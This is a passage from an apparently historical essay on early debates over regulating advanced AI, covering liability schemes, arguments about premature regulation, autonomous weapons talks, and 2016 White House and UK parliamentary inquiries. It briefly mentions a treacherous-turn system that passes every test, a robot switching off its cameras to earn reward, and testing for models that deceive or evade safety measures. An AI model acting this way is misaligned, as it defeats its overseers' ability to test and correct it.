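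The dispute continued after companies began to release large models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the short-term dangers of proprietary AI far greater than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open systems. LeCun compares the danger of a few companies controlling what people read with what criminals might do with a free model. He does not address Bostrom's worry that openness could leave a careful developer no time to take precautions.

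### Criteria for policies on superintelligence

The racing and openness papers each examine one problem. In *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked more generally what a good policy should achieve. They released the first version in 2016 and revised it substantially in 2018. They identified features that distinguish the arrival of superintelligence from ordinary policy problems, and used these to derive "desiderata", considerations that deserve more weight in long-term AI policy than elsewhere. They wrote for AI companies, investors and non-governmental organisations as well as for states.

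The book chapter version, *Public policy and superintelligent AI* (2020), has four groups of criteria: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency concerns the size of the gains and losses. Superintelligence could bring enormous benefits or a permanent disaster, so it matters more than usual to make progress safely and prevent a destructive race.

Allocation is about who benefits. If one company builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth bears some of the risk, including people nobody consulted, so everyone has a claim to a share of the benefits as compensation. Sharing would also be unusually cheap, because in a vastly richer world a tiny fraction of total wealth could satisfy many people's wishes.

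Population is the least familiar of the four. Governments can normally assume that their populations will change slowly, but someone could copy a digital mind in minutes. If such minds can suffer, policymakers have to consider their welfare. If they can vote, whoever makes the most copies could win an election. In the openness paper, Bostrom described owners adding digital workers until the last one earned only enough to cover its running costs. If a country protected the workers' welfare, the work might move abroad.

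Process is about how people make decisions. Superintelligence could change the world quickly and in ways with little precedent, so officials would need to understand the technology, act fast and change course when they turn out to be wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues wanted their criteria to hold across different political philosophies. They compared the criteria to a vector field, a map on which an arrow at each point shows a direction. Someone who favours free markets and someone who favours equality start from different points, but both have reason to want the benefits of superintelligence spread more widely than those of an ordinary invention, even if they still disagree about how widely. This is a good way to find common ground because neither has to convert the other first.

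It also limits what the criteria can settle. They indicate which way policy should move but not how far, and some of them conflict. Acting quickly, for instance, leaves little time to consult everyone who bears the risk. The criteria could help someone assess a proposal to license AI developers, but they don't determine whether governments should adopt it. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* states that it is not a policy proposal. FLI's grant call had asked whether a given policy could be verified, enforced and adopted, and the *Desiderata* left those questions to others.

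### Certification and liability

The most detailed proposal came from outside the institutes. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in private practice, posted a draft of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* online at the end of May 2015, and the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published a version in spring 2016. Scherer had some contact with the AI safety community, since he thanked Daniel Dewey, who co-drafted the Puerto Rico letter, and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI for their comments.

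Legal scholars had written little on the subject. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) on Scherer's article attributed this partly to a libertarian, anti-government streak among leading AI thinkers and developers. The policy options under discussion were also crude. *AGI Risk and Friendly AI Policy Solutions* (Nota, 2015) listed four: do nothing, leave research to independent organisations, fund it publicly, or regulate AI strictly.

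Scherer began with why AI is hard to regulate. A law has to define what it covers, and the leading textbook alone offered eight definitions of AI. A definition based on rational action would include harmless chess programs and leave out a dangerous program that behaves irrationally. Scherer settled for a deliberately circular definition of AI as machines that perform tasks that would require intelligence if a person did them.

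Regulators would also struggle to intervene before any harm occurs. Someone can write AI code on a laptop in a dorm room, which is harder for regulators to find than a nuclear plant, a large building with a known owner. Scherer gave the example of scikit-learn, a free library of machine learning code. On one day in April 2015, nine people made 19 changes to it, and those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. A company might later build the library into a product that none of these contributors had imagined. The company could also keep the rest of its code secret, or move its research abroad if the rules at home became too strict.

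Courts face a different difficulty when they assign blame after an accident, because the designers may not have been able to foresee what the system did. Companies want AI to find solutions that people would miss. C-Path, a program that studied breast cancer, surprised specialists by finding that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's outlook better than the cancer cells did. A system may also learn new behaviour after it is sold. A court might decide it would be unfair to hold the designers responsible, which could leave the victims with no one to sue.

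Scherer still thought regulation was feasible, mainly because large organizations were likely to build the most capable systems. Google had reportedly paid $500 million for DeepMind, and governments, large companies and research institutions ran most of the world's fastest computers. If advanced AI needed computers that powerful, its developers would be easy to find.

He then considered how to divide the work of regulation among the branches of government. Legislatures have the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should accept, but they lack expertise. Agencies can hire experts and act before an accident. Courts are good at establishing what happened in a particular case but poor at judging a whole technology, because the jury hears about the one product that failed and little about the benefits of the rest.

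His proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act gives each of them a part:

1. The legislature sets the goal, which is AI that is safe, secure, under human control and aligned with human interests. It creates an agency to pursue this goal and approves the agency's definition of AI.
2. Developers test their systems under the agency's rules. These might ban tests on networked computers, on robots or above a certain level of computing power, so that nothing can affect the outside world.
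3. A developer that wants a certificate hands over its full source code and test results. The agency runs its own tests and may certify the system only for certain uses.
4. If a certified system causes harm, the victims must prove negligence. If the companies responsible cannot pay, a fund run by the agency covers the shortfall.
5. If an uncertified system causes harm, everyone who developed, sold or operated it is strictly liable, which means liable even if they were careful. The victims can recover the full amount from any one of them.

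The agency would encourage certification by reducing developers' liability, without banning anything. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in damage. Without a certificate, its developer faces an expected bill of $1 million, however careful it has been. With one, it pays only if victims can prove negligence. If there is a one in ten chance that they could, the expected bill falls to $100,000, so the certificate is worth up to $900,000 to the developer. Shops and other sellers would also have reason to avoid careless suppliers, since a victim could sue the seller for the whole sum. The agency would have much more power than the federal robotics commission Ryan Calo proposed in 2014, which would mainly have advised other parts of government.

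Liability would also change the race between developers. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2, enmity is 1, and a team that causes a disaster must pay damages equal to the value of winning safely. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, its rival can overtake only by going below 0.5. At 0.5, the rival's expected damages equal its expected gain, so it has no reason to try. The leader can therefore keep its lead at a safety level of 0.7, compared with 0.2 if there were no liability.

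Liability works only if a court and a company able to pay survive the disaster. No company could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed millions, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Scherer conceded that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, governments might need something closer to drug regulation, which bars companies from selling a product until an agency approves it. His scheme therefore suits driverless cars and trading programs better than the systems that worried Bostrom.

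Testing is another weak point for very capable systems. A system capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn could pass every test, so the agency might certify it in good faith, which would reduce its developer's liability.

The agency would also need staff who understood the latest AI. Scherer expected this to be hard, because companies pay specialists more than a government can and experts in current methods may not understand future ones. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, later proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators, which could develop the technical expertise that governments lack. But a private regulator that depends on AI companies for its income has a reason to be lenient, so the government would still need enough expertise to supervise it.

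Others have since returned to liability as a tool. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate to set legal standards for advanced AI products. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that their models cause. It would also prevent developers from defending themselves by arguing that a model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly, which would close the gap that Scherer feared in the courts.

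### Principles without proposals

In June 2017 Brundage praised the *Desiderata* to Wiblin but thought its authors would be the first to admit they were "still at the high level principles stage". In his view, people in the field understood better than a few years earlier what they wanted to avoid and what a good proposal would look like, but they did not yet have "anything super actionable".

Brundage's example was an arms race in autonomous weapons. In January 2017 participants at an FLI conference at Asilomar in California had agreed on a set of principles that included avoiding one. Brundage welcomed the principles, but said it was not clear what any individual could do to stop such a race. *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on policy and strategy in the University of Cambridge's repository, has the same limitation. The immediate steps it recommends are sensible preparation for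 a policy, but they do not specify what policy a minister should adopt. They are more research, regular conferences, planning for different scenarios and better forecasting tools such as prediction markets.

Scherer's proposed act is a partial exception. A legislator could have turned it into a bill, although the agency would still have had to define AI and set the standards for certification. The act was also least convincing on catastrophic risks, which Brundage was discussing, and Brundage's judgement seems right for superintelligence.

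Brundage sketched one mechanism himself. AI developers could agree to give access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only to those who accepted safety monitoring and followed certain best practices. Developers would then have a self-interested reason to join, which the racing paper's appeals for trust do not guarantee. Brundage said the idea was not fully worked out. It would fail, for example, if the strongest developers did not need anyone else's breakthroughs.

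He thought the easy first step for governments was to employ people who understood AI, a case he had also made with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. He was wary of governments taking the lead, because officials who came to see AI as a matter of national security might speed up the race he wanted to prevent.

Brundage was hopeful all the same. He compared AI policy with technical AI safety a few years earlier, when *Superintelligence* had given researchers a description of the problem and a vocabulary but no concrete research agenda. Research agendas soon followed, and he expected policy to develop similarly, through models, case studies and then specific proposals. Policy took longer than the comparison suggests. *Advanced AI governance*, a much later review of the field, lists many concrete proposals, including licensing and pauses in development, but notes that the organised literature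 still contains more work describing the problem than drafting solutions.

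## The dispute over whether it was too early to regulate

Many people who feared advanced AI did not yet want a legislature to pass anything like Scherer's act. They thought that nobody knew enough to write good rules and that bad ones would be hard to undo.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons

Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, called advocacy for regulation premature in its August 2015 report on AI risks, because it thought people understood both the risks and the policy options poorly. But funding research on the risks might itself prompt governments to regulate. Open Philanthropy reasoned that governments might regulate AI even without such funding, and guessed that careful analysis would make unnecessary rules less likely and necessary ones better. It thought technical research was especially unlikely to prompt regulation, because rules would seem less necessary if computer scientists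 were visibly taking the risks seriously.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, went further in a 2016 post that made AI risk a major priority for Open Philanthropy, arguing that early regulation could do harm. He thought the AI of the day did a lot of good and posed few risks, so slowing it down would bring little benefit, and rules might drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that people paid to think about the misuse of AI had a reason to attract as much attention to it as possible, and that exaggerated press coverage could lead to bad rules. AI researchers who opposed those rules might then turn against any discussion of risk, which Karnofsky wanted them to lead.

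He thought premature regulation was by then "already a live risk". He was therefore interested in funding institutions that could give credible public advice on whether and when governments should intervene, even if they only argued against intervention for the foreseeable future. He also wanted policy experts to determine how governments and companies should respond to different scenarios, and to work with AI researchers to identify signs that a scenario was becoming more likely.

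The danger he described did not arise in the next few years, because no major government passed a law aimed at advanced AI. This is consistent with Open Philanthropy's theory that good analysis prevents bad rules, but equally consistent with governments never having been close to acting.

There is a little more evidence on hostility. Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy had asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers, deliberately seeking out sceptics, and had held 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few likely ones declined to talk. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the question, so a loud campaign for regulation could still have turned them against it. Open Philanthropy did not run such a campaign, and the warning went largely untested.

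Its guess that expert attention would reduce the demand for rules looks wrong. By July 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies had called for an American-led framework for managing AI, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. One of them was Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on its 2015 report and now ran Anthropic. AI had become far more capable in the meantime, but these leaders had paid attention to the risks for years and wanted more regulation.

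### Whether anyone knew what to regulate

Another of the three, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had wanted regulation all along. In March 2015, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he called on every government to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the post that week.

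Altman wanted a new American agency to look for groups anywhere in the world that seemed to be training a superhuman system. Companies would periodically show regulators what their AI could do, without having to explain how. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, get human approval for each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review some of their code. The first superhuman system would also have to be incapable of harming humanity, though Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement this rule. He expected readers to complain that the proposal was too vague, and he agreed. Karnofsky and Amodei had both read drafts, so the two sides were in contact.

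Altman also answered the worry that regulation would push development abroad. He doubted that a little regulation would cancel out American companies' huge head start in talent.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, took the opposite view in a BBC interview later that year. "I think it's much too early to think about regulation," he told Ahmed, in *Google’s Demis Hassabis*. In embryology, he said, regulators can point to something physical and ask whether society wants it. AI was harder to define, and researchers did not yet know how to build a machine's goals or which values to give it. He expected the next decade's experiments to show what a regulatory framework should contain. He did want the debate to start immediately, although he put human-level AI "many decades away" in a lecture that November, according to the Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?*

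Hassabis has since revised the date for artificial general intelligence to around 2030, give or take a year, in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. His forecast about what researchers would learn was only partly right. He said at Stanford that leading scientists still would not agree on even a short list of necessary checks, because AI was advancing faster than their understanding of it.

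In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers (The Indian Express, *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*). Developers would submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would test for cybersecurity and biological threats, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around safety measures. It could also slow the industry if needed (Constantin 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). None of this requires a regulator to know which values a machine should have, so Hassabis set a lower bar for regulation in 2026 than he had in 2015.

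Detailed rules written in 2015 might still have failed. Hassabis said at Stanford that the one scientific surprise of the previous 15 years was how well transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots, could learn language from the internet without acting in the world. If the head of DeepMind did not foresee this, a regulator probably would not have either, and might have written rules for agents that learn by playing games. He also said that any rule even two years old would almost certainly be wrong. That is an argument against detailed rules at any date, but it does not show that governments should do nothing until the science settles.

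Altman's list illustrates the difference. A ban on network connections would suit few of today's developers, because they sell access to their models online. He also suggested that companies regularly show regulators what their systems can do, which is close to what Hassabis proposed in 2026. Finding secret projects looks harder than it did in 2015. In the 2023 OpenAI statement *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

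No government imposed strict rules in 2015, so the fear that such rules would drive research abroad went untested. The same objection came up in 2026, when ITPro asked why Chinese companies would submit to an American body. Hassabis answered that they would do so to reach American customers, since the tests would eventually become compulsory for models released in the American market. A company that moved its laboratory abroad would still have to submit to the tests or give up those customers. A foreign military project would not have this reason to comply.

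Waiting may also have made a race between AI companies harder to prevent. Hassabis described the companies as caught in much the kind of race that FHI's researchers had modelled in 2013. He said he had worried about such a race 10 or 15 years earlier and would have preferred to build general AI slowly, in a shared research facility like the physics laboratory CERN. An agreement in 2015 would have needed fewer companies to sign it, though it might still have collapsed once chatbots made the technology so valuable.

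### Policies that already applied to AI

Andrew McAfee, who had spoken at Puerto Rico on the economics of AI, tweeted in 2015 that it was "way too early for explicit AI policy / regulation" and recommended FLI's website in the same tweet. Brundage and Bryson replied to both McAfee and Hassabis in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016). McAfee had equated policy with regulation by joining them with a slash, and much of the reply distinguishes the two.

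Some people wanted to wait because AI was still at an early stage. Brundage and Bryson answered that it already affected billions of people. Google's parent company had become the world's most valuable company by using AI to deliver search results and advertisements, and Uber's drivers navigated using algorithms from AI research. Others feared that clumsy policy would hold back a useful technology. Brundage and Bryson replied that policy includes much more than restrictions. Governments can also speed up a technology or change its direction, and they may have the most influence while it is young.

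Their answer about AI's maturity does not fully address Hassabis's point, because he was talking about general AI, which did not exist. Google's success is a good reason to have a policy on search engines, but a government can learn little about superintelligence from it. The point about restrictions is stronger and also answers most of Karnofsky's objections, because hiring AI experts into government does not slow research or drive it abroad.

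Brundage and Bryson also argued that governments were, in effect, already governing AI. Some policies applied to it directly, such as state laws on driverless cars and military funding of AI research. Others affected it indirectly. For example, patent law influences who can sell an algorithm, and a higher minimum wage gives employers more reason to automate. Officials were also making long-term plans that ignored AI, such as education policies meant to last 15 or 20 years. A government that decided to wait would therefore be keeping a patchwork of policies affecting AI that nobody had planned as a whole.

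Most of their proposals were about expertise. The Department of Transportation had needed NASA's help to investigate reports of Toyota cars accelerating unexpectedly, which they took as a sign of how little regulators knew about such systems. They supported a federal commission like the one Ryan Calo had proposed for robotics, but one that also covered AI. They also supported laws that would let agencies hire specialists quickly at competitive pay. An "AI Extension Service", inspired by the services that advise farmers, would help non-profits, small businesses and local governments use AI, and would make government work more attractive to experts.

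They also wanted civilian agencies to fund a larger share of AI research, with work on safety and ethics built into technical projects. The Human Genome Project had funded research on its ethical and social implications, but many people thought this had changed neither policy nor the science. Finally, they wanted the government to prepare for several possible futures, including one in which AI could compete with people across most mental work.

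This advice has held up well. An agency needs years to recruit and train people, and Open Philanthropy had given a similar reason for starting safety research early. Expertise would also have been useful whatever kind of AI was developed. Ten years later, Hassabis was still proposing a new American body to test the most capable models. But a commission founded in 2016 might have lost good staff over several years with little to do, or looked for something to restrict.

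### Flynn's advice to wait

The dispute was also about what researchers should propose. Flynn (2017) reported in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* a "wide consensus" against proposing concrete policies too soon. Nobody knew, for instance, whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents, as Scherer had proposed for uncertified systems. Early steps are also hard to reverse. A group that has just lobbied for a law will struggle to get the opposite law passed, and stopping an arms race is harder than starting one.

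Flynn advised waiting until the overall picture was clear, with a few exceptions such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races. He distrusted even rules of thumb that had worked well in other fields. He had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that openness might be harmful and that invasive surveillance might be good.

The main reply came from klevanoff, a forum user who claimed an inside view of Washington (*All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*). Klevanoff agreed that early mistakes can be hard to correct, but thought that delay could do as much damage, because other people would propose policies in the meantime, most of them with less care, and would gain the standing to be heard later. China had just published a national AI strategy, and Washington think tanks were starting to hire. Officials who first heard about AI as a safety problem might also think about it differently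 from those who first heard about it as a military advantage. Klevanoff added that public proposals attract critics who improve them, and that mistakes do less harm early, while people can still reverse them. Another reader suggested starting with policy on existing AI, where people could build a reputation before the long-term questions became clearer.

Flynn's advice depended on research resolving the uncertainty in reasonable time, which did not happen. Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field. They agreed on very little and disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be even less consensus than a few years before. *Components of strategic clarity* described much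 the same uncertainty in July 2022. Anyone who had strictly followed Flynn's advice would still have been waiting when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Muehlhauser did think that some research had helped a little, and he singled out CSET's work on semiconductor supply chains and related policy options. CSET is the Georgetown centre where, according to Brookings, Flynn became a research fellow. An analyst can study who makes chipmaking machines without first deciding how superintelligence will arrive. Concrete policy research may therefore be one way to get a clearer picture, whereas Flynn's sequence mostly placed such research after the picture had become clearer.

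His advice to build skills and influence, to be ready if the time for action was short, held up better. Muehlhauser recommended much the same four years later. He thought the period when people would make the most important decisions, if there was one, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

Klevanoff was right that governments would not wait for researchers to agree. ITPro reported that by mid-2026 the American government was pressing developers to submit models for testing a month before release. Nobody can say whether earlier proposals from the field would have produced better policy. The effect of early framing is just as hard to isolate, because safety researchers never stayed silent. They published the Puerto Rico letter and spoke to the press well before they had policies to recommend.

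The idea of learning from small mistakes has had no real test either, since governments made hardly any early rules for advanced AI. The closest case is driverless cars, where American states passed different testing laws and can amend the ones they get wrong. Klevanoff admitted that people may not know in advance which steps they can reverse, and suggested research on that question. Flynn's example, an arms race, probably can't be reversed, because a country that starts one by mistake cannot end it alone.

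## Governments and international bodies in 2015 and 2016

While researchers argued over whether to propose anything, a few officials had begun asking them questions. The earliest regular talks between governments on AI were about weapons. During 2016 the White House, a committee of British MPs and the European Parliament each examined AI more broadly, and people from the small institutes spoke at or submitted evidence to several of these inquiries.

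### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. In May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016, its member states held informal expert meetings in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Researchers took part as invited speakers, including Stuart Russell, who briefed the delegates on AI in 2015. Campaigners such as Article 36, Heather Roff's partner on her FLI grant, lobbied the delegations.

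Article 36 wanted states to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, explained the idea to the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in May 2016 (*Oral evidence*, 2016). If a commander chooses one object and the weapon strikes it, a human is clearly in control. Control is weaker if the commander names a type of object and a limited area and lets the weapon find the targets. If the weapon has a broad list of target types and searches a large area for a long time, the commander can hardly predict where it will strike.

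Moyes thought weapons of the last kind would also strain the law of war, which obliges commanders to judge whether each attack is proportionate. A commander who launched a single "attack" on vehicles spread across several towns could not know enough about every street to make that judgement. He wanted new rules within humanitarian law, partly because countries already interpreted the existing ones differently.

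The British government disagreed. In November 2015 it told the convention's members that it was "not convinced of the value" of further guidelines or legislation, because humanitarian law already covered all weapons. The American government also emphasized existing law, and its officials pointed out that "meaningful human control" was an undefined term. Moyes answered that the word "meaningful" was there to make states debate and define it.

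At an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015, FLI released an open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They did not object to cruise missiles, or to drones whose targets people choose. The signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years, not decades, and argued that an arms race was virtually inevitable if any major military power developed them. They also argued that these weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no costly or scarce materials, so they would become cheap and eventually reach terrorists and dictators.

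The point about materials is also an argument against a ban, because it makes compliance harder to check. Inspectors can verify a nuclear agreement partly by tracking uranium, but a small armed drone that needs a human's approval to fire may look the same as one that doesn't. The letter was too short to address this problem.

In December 2016 the convention's members agreed to set up a formal group of governmental experts, as Moyes had hoped. The letter may have helped, but the talks had begun more than a year before it. The talks also had little to do with advanced AI, because a weapon can be autonomous and dangerous without it.

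Superintelligence came up once at the United Nations, on 14 October 2015, when Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark spoke in New York at an event organised by Georgia's mission and the UN's crime and justice research institute, UNICRI. The meeting was mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Bostrom and Tegmark could speak directly to diplomats, but no government had to respond because it was a side event. The closest thing to a result was the centre for AI and robotics that UNICRI later opened in The Hague.

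### The White House workshops and report

In the United States, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, was responsible for the work. In May 2016 the administration set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, with members from 20 departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the CIA and the National Security Agency. Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer, chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser at OSTP, was its secretary.

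OSTP held five public workshops that summer with universities and other partners:

- law and governance, in Seattle on 24 May;
- AI for social good, in Washington on 7 June;
- the future of AI, in Palo Alto on 23 June;
- safety and control, in Pittsburgh on 28 June;
- social and economic effects, in New York on 7 July.

More than 2,000 people attended in total. OSTP also asked the public for written comments and received 161. Commenters generally thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time, which was much the same advice Open Philanthropy was giving its readers.

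The National Science and Technology Council published the subcommittee's findings on 12 October as *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most of the report is about AI already in use or close to it, such as driverless cars, drones and software that helps judges decide on bail. The council also discussed advanced AI, describing how an "intelligence explosion" might leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It noted that this was a long-standing theme of science fiction and that some influential industry leaders, presumably Musk and Gates, had recently drawn attention to it.

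The council concluded that such fears "should have little impact on current policy", reasoning that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, which would build the capacity to handle worse ones, and investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

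This argument is better than simply dismissing the risk, and it holds for some policies, but not for the speed of AI research. Agencies need technical staff in either case, as Brundage and Bryson had argued, and the council recommended bringing more of them in. But the council also wanted more federal money for AI, partly to speed up progress. Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, had said at the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was not having enough of it. Someone who took Bostrom's risks seriously would at least have asked whether faster progress left less time to prepare, but the council treated speed as a benefit and did not discuss this.

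The council's forecast is also hard to reconcile with its own evidence. The covering letter describes human-level general AI as "very unlikely" within 20 years, meaning before late 2036. Yet the council cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between those two answers gives about 40% by 2036. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and had good reasons to distrust them, including a review it cited which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. That finding is also a reason to doubt the council's own confidence. Demis Hassabis's current estimate for general AI, around 2030, is well within the 20 years.

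The most useful part on advanced AI discusses how a government could tell it was coming. Officials had asked researchers which milestones to watch for and got three kinds of answer. Some researchers would look for a single system that can handle broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does all the housework as well as a person. Others would look for one method that replaces several specialised ones. A third group would look for progress on particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, where a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

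The council recommended that the subcommittee track these milestones and report on them regularly to senior officials, that the government watch for them in other countries, and that companies warn the government when they were close to reaching one. It added that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive. The advice was sensible. Large language models have since largely met the second and third milestones, while progress on the housework robot has been slower.

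### How safety research reached the White House

The research community's influence is clearest in the council's pages on safety. Dario Amodei spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop a week after he and five colleagues released the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Several other speakers referred to it, and the council reprinted its list of problems in full. The problems all concern a cleaning robot. If its makers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras. It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It also has to behave sensibly in an office after training in a factory, and know when to ask people about things they can't check often.

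Like Bostrom's paperclip factory, the robot that switches off its cameras does what its makers asked for rather than what they wanted. Officials could accept the robot example without believing anything about superintelligence, which probably explains why it gained more acceptance than the factory. The drawback was that the council presented such problems as practical engineering problems and did not connect them to its earlier pages on losing control. Its main recommendation on them was that AI and safety professionals should work together to build a mature field of safety engineering.

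The council also cited FLI's Puerto Rico conference and a study of past AI predictions by two FHI researchers and a colleague. So by 2016 the president's advisers at least knew of the small institutes' work. Timelines Wiki lists the administration's efforts to understand AI as one sign that AI safety was becoming mainstream that year.

Jason Matheny, who had worked at FHI earlier in his career, became director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) in August 2015. IARPA funds high-risk research that might help American intelligence agencies. Matheny had joined it in 2009 and ran it until 2018. An agency director decides what to fund and sits on the committees that write government plans, a different kind of access from a workshop or a letter.

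Matheny co-chaired the task force behind the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which the White House released together with the council's report. A short passage on long-term safety raises the possibility that AI systems will one day repeatedly improve their own software. It lists research that would help keep them safe, including ways to confine a system during testing and to have it learn its users' values. This passage is much closer to the concerns of FHI and MIRI than anything the council recommended. Matheny was not necessarily responsible for it, since the task force drew on many agencies and the research priorities attached to the Puerto Rico letter had already covered similar ground in public.

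In his 2017 guide, Brundage named IARPA and OSTP as places in the American government where someone might work on long-term AI policy. He was not sure which part of government would be best, and he thought governments were rarely the source of new ideas on the subject.

The work at OSTP had little time to take effect. In December the Executive Office of the President published a follow-up report on automation and jobs, which called for "aggressive policy action" to help the workers who would lose out. Donald Trump had already won the presidential election, and the officials who had organised the workshops were about to leave. The next administration could easily drop the request that a subcommittee watch for milestones.

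### The House of Commons inquiry

The British inquiry began because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when the Commons Science and Technology Committee asked for one. According to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the committee opened its investigation on 22 March 2016. It received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses in two sessions. Three of its members visited DeepMind on 6 June, where they met Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman.

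This inquiry was close to the one Bowerman's team had once hoped for. FHI, CSER, the Global Priorities Project and FLI sent a joint submission, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI gave evidence in person on 24 May, alongside Moyes.

On the first panel that day, Nick Jennings, speaking for a Royal Society working group, had called general AI "an extremely long way away". The MPs brought up *The Terminator*, *Star Trek* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, until the chair, Nicola Blackwood, asked to be drawn back "from the apocalyptic abyss". She also asked Cotton-Barratt about timing. He cited surveys in which the average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He admitted that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought they knew the technology better than outsiders.

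Blackwood then asked what legislators should do. Cotton-Barratt replied that it was too early to answer many of the long-term questions definitively, and that legislators should not try to. Instead, he said, when they made rules for the AI of the next few years, they should check that the rules would still work if systems became far more capable. He also suggested that the government support academic research on making AI act in line with human interests. He said that reasonable people disagreed about how hard this would be, and that the government should not assume it would be easy.

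She also asked whether there was little research on checking such systems because it was too early or because too few people were doing it. He said it was mostly because too few people were doing it. With most technologies, he said, it is better to wait, because researchers learn more from things that exist. He made an exception for AI only because its effects might be so extreme.

This careful advice matched what Flynn later told researchers about holding back proposals. But it left the MPs with little to recommend, because testing rules against much more powerful systems is useful when drafting a law, and there was no AI law to draft.

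The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on 12 October, the same day that the White House published its own conclusions. One of the report's 99 paragraphs covers general AI. In it, the MPs noted that people still disagreed about whether general AI was possible and when it might arrive. They also quoted the 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, which warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. They did not take the matter further. When the findings came out, the committee's interim chair, Tania Mathias, said in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*.

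Technical safety work fared better here too. In their section on checking that AI behaves as intended, the MPs mentioned *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a "kill switch" that DeepMind was developing with Oxford academics. The Strategic AI Research Centre counted this work on safe interruption among its first papers.

Witnesses told the committee that AI needed a suitable governance framework. Some, including the industry group techUK, warned that too much regulation at this stage could stifle innovation, and the committee concluded that it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector. Its main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would include lawyers, social scientists and philosophers as well as computer scientists. It would set out principles for AI and advise the government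 on any regulation needed to limit its progress. The MPs did not explain what limits they had in mind, but few official documents of the time raised the possibility of limiting AI's progress.

The four institutes had asked for something very similar. Their submission proposed a commission like the one Baroness Warnock led in the 1980s on the ethics of in vitro fertilisation, which preceded the creation of Britain's fertility regulator. Jennings also praised Warnock's approach, and the innovation charity Nesta had called for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" that February, so the institutes can't take all the credit. Still, this is the clearest case from these two years in which the institutes asked a legislature for something specific and its members recommended it. It supports Bowerman's view that the field lacked proposals more than it lacked access. The Oxford Martin School (2016) soon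 pointed out that its researchers had contributed evidence.

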